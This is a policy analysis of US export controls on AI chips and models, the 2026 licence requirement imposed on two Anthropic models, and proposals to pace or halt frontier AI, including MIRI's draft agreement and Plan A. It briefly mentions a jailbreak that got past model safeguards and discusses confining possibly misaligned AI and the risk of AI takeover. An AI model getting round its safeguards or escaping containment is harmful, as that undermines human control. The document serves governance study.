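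The government nevertheless imposed a control on two models in between. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from anywhere outside the United States and by foreign persons inside it. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

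The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the letter. Officials acted after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find. The government has published too little evidence for outsiders to settle the dispute.

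The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Such a letter could stop the spread of a dangerous model within a day, while an ordinary rule takes months. But a government can also use one against a company it dislikes, and Rozenshtein notes that the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

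The letter's legal basis is uncertain. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, so the letter could plausibly stop Anthropic from giving the weights to foreign employees. Customers, however, never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Rozenshtein doubts that this remote use counts as an export. Some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, but the letter was directed at the models, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out.

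The controls on both models are no longer in force. In late June, Commerce exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the remaining restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 was available to the public again from 1 July. Mythos 5 went first to US organisations, and Anthropic committed to coordinating with the government before widening access (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement (Baran, 2026). It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, without imposing an export control.

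Critics doubt that such controls can work. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered goods that an inspector can trace. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the letter drove customers to foreign suppliers, and point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. The episode shows how quickly a rival can exploit lost trust, but it doesn't show that the control led anyone to build a new model, since Z.ai must have trained its model before the letter.

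They also write that the ban locked most engineers at US developers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Even so, a control that excludes some of a company's safety researchers reduces the time available for safety research. And because it governs who may use a finished model, it does not by itself delay development of the next one.

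### Copying a model from its answers

To distil a leading model, a developer needs a very large number of its answers and some compute, but not the model's weights or the chips that trained it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. These figures cover only what one company detected, and they do not show how much the exchanges improved the developers' own models.

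Companies can respond by verifying customers' identities, looking for groups of accounts that ask systematic questions, and warning one another about them. A determined copier can still spread questions over more accounts or buy access from a reseller. Closing the service to all foreigners would block most of these routes, but the events of June showed the drawbacks of doing so. Keeping a model inside the company gives the most complete protection, but it also denies access to the public and outside safety researchers.

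### Enforcement and the bills before Congress

The effectiveness of these rules depends on enforcement, and BIS is a small agency. Its enforcement budget is $122 million, and it has asked Congress for $301 million, according to S&P Global. BIS also faces constraints other than money. By July 2026, it had added no company to its blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008.

Members of Congress have proposed bills to close several of the gaps. The Chip Security Act would target smuggling by requiring exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. The MATCH Act would press allied governments to match US restrictions on chipmaking machines, and would extend US jurisdiction to their companies' sales if they did not.

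The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, soon after the government had opened the way for H200 exports. Congress could block a sale by joint resolution within a set period, but the president could veto the resolution. The bill would therefore make any loosening of export controls slower and more visible, but would not reliably prevent it.

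The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over foreign access to controlled technology through a network. Rozenshtein reports that the House passed it in January 2026. The act would give BIS a stronger legal basis for controlling rented computing than the November rule, which has to do so by regulating the sale and transfer of chips. It could also settle whether BIS may restrict remote use of a model, although BIS would first have to make the model a controlled item again.

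None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

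## Measuring how far export controls have slowed China

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States, and its best models are some months behind. Export controls caused part of each gap. Analysts can estimate the gaps fairly directly by counting chips and testing models, but they can only infer how much the controls contributed, because nobody knows how many chips China would have had without the controls.

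### The gap in computing power

AI chips vary so much in computing power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

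Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and the average Nvidia chip has about 3.9 times. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% within Epoch's uncertainty range.

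Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives similar shares of 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. Anthropic is an interested party and campaigns for tighter controls. The paper's figures match those of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) and probably come from the same analysis. Epoch's estimate is a better check because it starts from the supply of memory.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year contain Chinese-made HBM, while 750,000 use slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

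Chinese developers have more compute than these shares suggest, because they also use American chips bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smugglers had brought some 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

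ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI compute in two ways. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that number estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million, though he concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Google alone holds about 5 million, according to Epoch AI.

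CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected a smaller gap for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. But it counted weak and strong chips alike and left out smuggled and rented ones. Its more important argument is that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match the largest American training runs. CSIS thought China could already do this at the time, when the largest American cluster had about 100,000 chips.

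American clusters have since grown much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

Tighter rules could widen the national gap. Anthropic cites a study that puts the US advantage at about 11 to one if the United States further restricts Chinese access to its chips. Estimates under the existing rules are lower, at seven to one from Epoch's customs data and nine to one from Parrack. The three estimates use different methods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much tighter rules would add.

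### The gap between the best models

To express a model gap in months, testers find out when the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, treats models like students taking an exam. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results, assuming that

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

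In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 and the newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but DeepSeek V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. The eight-month figure is more credible because developers cannot tune a model to tasks they have never seen.

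Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, from 2023 to the end of 2025. For early 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four months behind on average. On hacking tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the open-weight lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These figures are compatible with Amodei's judgement that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

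Some analysts thought China's gap with the US had almost closed when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index (2026). It also beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end code, which determines what users see (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*).

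But Kimi K3 did much worse in a joint British and American test of hacking skills. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. CAISI acknowledges that the score is uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Still, a model can lead at building web pages and be far behind at a more dangerous skill.

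Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best closed model. By early December, after further American releases, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Comparisons made just after a big Chinese release therefore tend to understate the usual gap.

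The gap was steadier when measured in months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro could attack simulated computer networks about as well as an Anthropic model from June, a lag of about four months.

Percentage gaps are easier to misread. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" and put the US lead in March at 2.7%, according to Business Today (2026), but measurements from the same spring showed a lag of four to eight months. A few percentage points can represent many months of progress, particularly on tests where the best models all score near the maximum. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* found gaps from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric.

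Most of these comparisons cover only publicly available models. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is larger than measured. Anthropic, for example, initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

### Why so large a computing gap costs China only months

Frontier AI advances so fast that even a severe shortage of compute amounts to a fairly short delay. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier developers use four times as much compute each year and that better algorithms make each unit three times as productive. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with equally good algorithms and one-twelfth of the compute can build today what the leader built a year ago. More generally, if the leader has R times the follower's compute and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year,

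lag in years = ln R / ln G.

With G = 12, the ratios above translate into these lags:

| Compute ratio | What it compares | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | A leading US company and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 6 months |
| 7 to 1 | New compute in the US and China since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 9 months |
| 11 to 1 | The US and China under tighter rules (Anthropic) | 12 months |
| 26 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 16 months |
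| 100 to 1 | The same in 2028, with Chinese HBM alone (Epoch AI) | 22 months |

The calculation is crude because it assumes that training runs differ in size as much as total compute does. It also depends on the growth rate, and if effective compute grew only sixfold a year, every lag would be about 40% longer. But the two ratios that describe today's developers give a lag of six to nine months, close to what the testers measure. A large gap in compute is therefore compatible with a small gap between models, even without copying.

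Copying shortens the lag further, because a developer that distils a better model can skip some of the research. How much this has helped is disputed. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own architecture. 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese developers only copy, but K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so its improvement is weak evidence about how much K3 owed to earlier copying.

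Chinese developers may also be able to devote a larger share of their compute to research than their American competitors. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Chinese companies probably need less compute to serve customers, although their lower prices mean that they handle more use per dollar of revenue.

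### How much of the gap the controls caused

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much the controls have added to China's lag. If China would have had twice its present compute without them, they have added ln 2 / ln 12 of a year, or a little over three months. If it would have had four times as much, they have added between six and seven months.

The strongest evidence that the controls have deprived China of a lot of compute comes from chip production. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. The controls now block legal access to both. They also keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. The scale of smuggling is further evidence, since buyers would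 not pay smugglers for chips they could get as easily in China.

The controls are not the only cause of the gap. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese developers lack the revenue, capital and chips to compete. Beijing has also caused some of the current chip shortage. In May 2026, the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled because the Chinese authorities had not cleared them, Forkast reported.

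France is a partial comparison, because its companies can buy American chips freely. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. China's DeepSeek-R1, released that January, scored about 139. Free access to chips is evidently not enough for a country to match the United States, or even China. But France has a much smaller economy and AI industry than China, so we cannot infer from this comparison how advanced China's AI would be without export controls.

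The trend is also hard to interpret. The lag has not grown since 2023, which might suggest that the controls are not holding China back more each year. But the lag might have disappeared without them, and stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips may have delayed much of the controls' effect.

### The case that the controls work

According to Anthropic, leading Chinese companies say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted US chips "huge, really huge". But executives who want more chips have a reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic chose the quotations. Anthropic also dismisses Chinese officials' claims that the controls are futile because it thinks the officials are probably trying to influence American policy, but the same could be true of the executives.

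The companies' behavior is better evidence. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The companies would hardly go to this trouble if Chinese chips were good enough.

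Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes for smuggled and rented chips, tightened controls on chipmaking machines and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China cannot match a breakthrough from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces.

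Anthropic offers these leads as illustrations, and the larger one would be hard to reach. In the simple model above, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of 12 to one, about what Anthropic expects from tighter rules, and a 24-month lead requires 144 to one. The ratio would approach 144 to one only if Chinese developers depended almost entirely on domestic chips.

Anthropic argues for a larger effect because more compute leads to better algorithms. Like Parrack, it expects this advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. The simple model leaves this out because it gives both sides the same algorithms. Even so, a lead of about one year seems a more realistic goal than two.

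### The case that they fail or backfire

The controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips and pushed Nvidia's share of the Chinese market below 60%. Huawei expects its AI chip sales to grow by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

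More customers could also help Huawei improve its chips. Frontier developers helped Nvidia improve its software by pushing it to its limits and exposing its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei now that the controls give them more reason to use its chips. This may have begun, as the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

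None of this brings China close to self-sufficiency at the frontier within a few years. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The forecast depends on when China can make its own advanced lithography machines. Epoch doubts that this will happen before 2030, but CSIS cites reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for volume production in 2027. CSIS also warns that China might conceal a breakthrough for a year or two. An early success would undermine the controls much sooner than Epoch expects.

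It is also unclear how much the controls contributed to China's push for self-sufficiency. Anthropic points out that China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. This supports Chung's argument that Beijing would build a domestic chip industry regardless, though the controls probably sped it up.

Another objection is that a shortage of chips leads Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Anthropic replies that efficiency cannot replace compute, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. Efficiency may also fail to close the gap because Chinese developers often publish their methods, and an American company that adopts one can apply it to several times as many chips.

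Critics also fear that the United States will lose influence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are beginning to train them, and suggests that the centre of AI development could move to China. If other countries come to rely on Chinese chips and models, threats to withhold American ones will matter less to them, and later controls will be less effective. This would not by itself make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

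### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Supporters and critics of export controls can both explain a Chinese lag of six months. Critics say the controls have failed because China has kept up, while supporters say they have worked because China might otherwise have drawn level. Determining who is right requires events for which the two sides predict different results.

Huawei's output after its foreign memory runs out will be one test of how far export controls have slowed China. Epoch AI predicts that Huawei will produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Output near that level would confirm that the controls on memory and chipmaking machines still hold Huawei back. Output of several million would mean that Chinese factories had improved much faster than expected or that smuggling had grown enormously.

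The November 2026 rule on rented chips could test the effect on models more directly. Once the rule covers existing rentals in February 2027, Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent abroad, should lose more compute than rivals that train inside China. If their models then fall behind their rivals' models, the loss of chips is the likely cause, because American defences against distillation affect all these companies. If nothing changes, either rented chips mattered less than Anthropic believes or the companies have found a way around the rule. Licensing records and the location of their training runs would help distinguish these two explanations.

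Conversely, if Beijing let its companies buy the H200 in large numbers and Chinese models then caught up on private tests, this would suggest that a chip shortage had been holding them back.

The best measure of the overall lead is how far Chinese models lag on tests that developers have not seen, tracked over several years. If enforcement improves and the lag grows towards 12 months, Anthropic's favourable scenario becomes more plausible. If Chinese developers lose most of their access to American chips and still stay four to eight months behind, compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe. The answer may not be clear before 2028.

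## Deciding what an agreement should limit

An agreement between the United States and China has to specify what it prohibits. The danger comes from what AI models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to forbid it. Drafters therefore propose limiting something earlier, such as the size of a training run, research that makes training more efficient, or the share of a company's chips used to develop its next model. Their proposals range from halting development for decades to letting companies continue more slowly.

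### A halt below today's frontier

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the strictest of these. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from the coalition's authorities, who also monitor them. Smaller runs need no approval and are not monitored.

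An agreement could bar anyone from keeping AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Under this limit, a university group could own enough chips for small experiments but could not secretly train a large model on them.

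The draft also restricts research that would lead to more capable general models or make the agreement harder to verify. Developers of medium-sized models could use only approved methods. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one of these models' training runs, that would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and companies could still develop specialised AI such as self-driving cars. An Executive Council would govern the agreement and could change the limits. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can act quickly, though with only two members, neither could outvote the other.

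Some proponents of a halt in AI development want it to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer an agreement that allows for a long halt because governments could later decide that a shorter one was enough.

The upper limit is below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B about five times. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous model. If the limit is too low, the world loses some useful AI, but if it is too high, the agreement may fail at its only purpose. They also expected algorithms to improve before any agreement took effect, so a training run at the limit would produce a better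 model by then than it did in 2025.

Another reason to set the limit low is that a ban on training does not stop the owner of an existing dangerous model from running it. Governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues say governments would also have to control use if a model could do much of the work of AI research. Models may already be starting to do that work, given METR's tentative estimate that help from AI explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If the two countries adopted the draft today, they would probably have to limit some uses of existing models too.

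### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Suppose that better algorithms multiply what developers can get out of each FLOP by g every year. A training run of C FLOP in t years' time then produces a model as capable as one that would take

C × gᵗ

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a training run at the upper limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The 16 chips that anyone may own could complete that run in 18 days.

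The limits last much longer if progress in algorithms slows down:

| Yearly gain from algorithms (g) | Run at the upper limit matches DeepSeek-R1 | Run without approval matches today's run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 years | 25 years |

The council could instead keep lowering the limits, by about two-thirds a year if g is 3. This would work for a while, but after a little over eight years a single H100 could do in three days what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, so inspectors would have to track individual chips. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

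Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like this would be more dangerous to an agreement than steady progress because the council would have little warning.

Erosion might be slower than the table suggests, because some inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer gave the same benefit as using about 6 times as much compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 28 times as much in runs of 10¹⁷. A limit on training size therefore also holds back some of the benefit of better algorithms. However, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP still allows runs ten million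 times larger than the largest of these, so it withholds only the gains that appear above 10²⁴ FLOP.

How much this matters depends on how researchers measured past progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, when training runs have hardly grown, so their figures are only slightly too high. The threefold estimate may overstate the erosion by more, because it covers many years in which training runs grew much larger. Even if the true figure were 2, a run small enough to need no approval would match the results of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in under seven years.

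A limit on training compute also doesn't cover the compute a model uses while answering. Developers can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, and the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine rules based on training compute. Companies could also have a model work on problems at length and then train its successor on the results.

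OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed limiting perplexity, a measure of how well a finished model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had to guess among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Improved algorithms would not weaken this limit, because a developer that reached it with less compute would still have to stop there. Pachocki wants developers to respect common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

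He acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures, but worse than other proposals if used alone.

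### A supervised climb to superintelligence

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a policy under which governments control the rise in AI capabilities and halt it only near the end. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors recommend the deal rather than predict it, but they try to forecast its consequences. They assume that the United States acts wisely and that other countries pursue their own interests.

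Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, describes how it unfolds in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and allow AI chips only in licensed data centres that both can inspect. They also set a ceiling on AI models' capabilities and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below the ceiling, and people everywhere can use them.

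The governments raise the ceiling fairly quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade, when AI reaches the level of top human geniuses. They choose this level because they expect that they could confine such systems to secure data centres even if the systems were misaligned. Nobody could rely on that with a superintelligence. The AI systems then work on alignment, among other problems, until around 2040, when people trust them enough to raise the ceiling again.

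Plan A treats research very differently from the MIRI draft. Companies may look for better algorithms, but they must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Companies keep their model weights private, because a covert project could run published weights immediately. The consortium also tries to make most progress come from more computing power instead of better algorithms, because governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

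Alexander gives several reasons not to go more slowly. Arms control treaties eventually end, as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did in 2026. A country might also hide a small share of its chips, and a covert project could use them to build a decisively powerful AI in somewhat more than a decade, according to the scenario's estimate. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in chips and algorithms makes dangerous AI cheaper to train. The two countries therefore aim to take no more than a decade or two to finish the work they needed time for.

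Plan A is vague about how the two governments would settle disagreements. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but includes no decision procedures. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a more favourable account, says the governments would decide on rules mainly through published research. Each side would see what the other was doing and, if it objected, they would discuss a ban.

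Publication would help the two governments discuss the same facts, but it would not settle a dispute. Suppose American officials consider a new training method safe and Chinese officials consider it dangerous. American companies may use the method if a ban requires both governments' consent, but not if permission does. The agreement must specify which rule applies, because a government that wants to go faster will prefer the first and a more cautious one will prefer the second.

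Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a more serious objection. Under Plan A, companies and countries accumulate chips, as well as algorithms that they know but are not allowed to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once and gain a large advantage almost immediately. The number of countries and companies able to do this would also rise through the 2030s. Plan A would have each side ensure that the other's data centres would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. If that worked, it would solve the problem with the chips, but the algorithms would remain public.

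The scenario also has a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which the world stops making frontier AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses this name for MIRI's agreement. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in the discussion of the group's announcement that Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. The group prefers Plan A mainly because it doubts that a complete stop would last. Someone who expects a stop to last, or thinks that more capable AI would not help much with safety, has reason to prefer Plan S.

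A commenter in the same discussion proposed an option between the two. Governments would severely restrict the supply of computing power but let research on algorithms continue, which would be slower with fewer chips. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. That would require algorithms to improve much more slowly than they have in the past, so the estimate depends on how much of their past improvement came from access to more compute.

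### Pacing

Pacing would leave most AI development legal. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, proposes no limit. Its signatories, who include Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, ask only for government help in creating the means to slow down, and a government could agree to this without ever slowing development.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. They suggest that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek an international agreement afterwards. Regulating US companies would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

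IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. For example, a threshold might be the point at which AI systems design and run most of a company's experiments without human review. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer.

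This version has few drawbacks if the danger never appears. But IFP expects that capabilities might still improve much faster under it than they do today, so it would not necessarily gain time. IFP's 23 recommendations are preparatory steps, such as more transparency from companies and more funding for CAISI. IFP also wants measures that do not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. This would be difficult without an agreement, because the first country to cross the threshold would have to slow down while others caught up.

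Amodei set out three steps in September 2026, though he does not insist on their order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

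In November, Amodei turned this into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without people setting the pace. His proposed waiting period would do this by letting a company train a model of any size but not use it for AI research right away. This would limit the feedback from one generation of models to the next while leaving human researchers free to keep improving them.

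Larsen and Dean make the most precise pacing proposal, which would limit how companies use their chips. Companies would report their compute use, and an independent auditor would check the reports. In their example, pacing cuts the share of compute a company uses for research into more capable models from 64% to 19%. The share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

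Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI self-improvement, by about a year. A rough calculation supports this. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, a cut from 64% to 15% roughly halves the speed, so an explosion that was a year away would be two years away. The estimate depends on how close the explosion is, and on the companies having no better use for the chips they keep. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up Plan A or Plan S.

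### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit of this kind. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits for frontier models. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

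A company could keep every promise in the accord and still train larger models as fast as before. Ignoring the accord would not break a law, though the company would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

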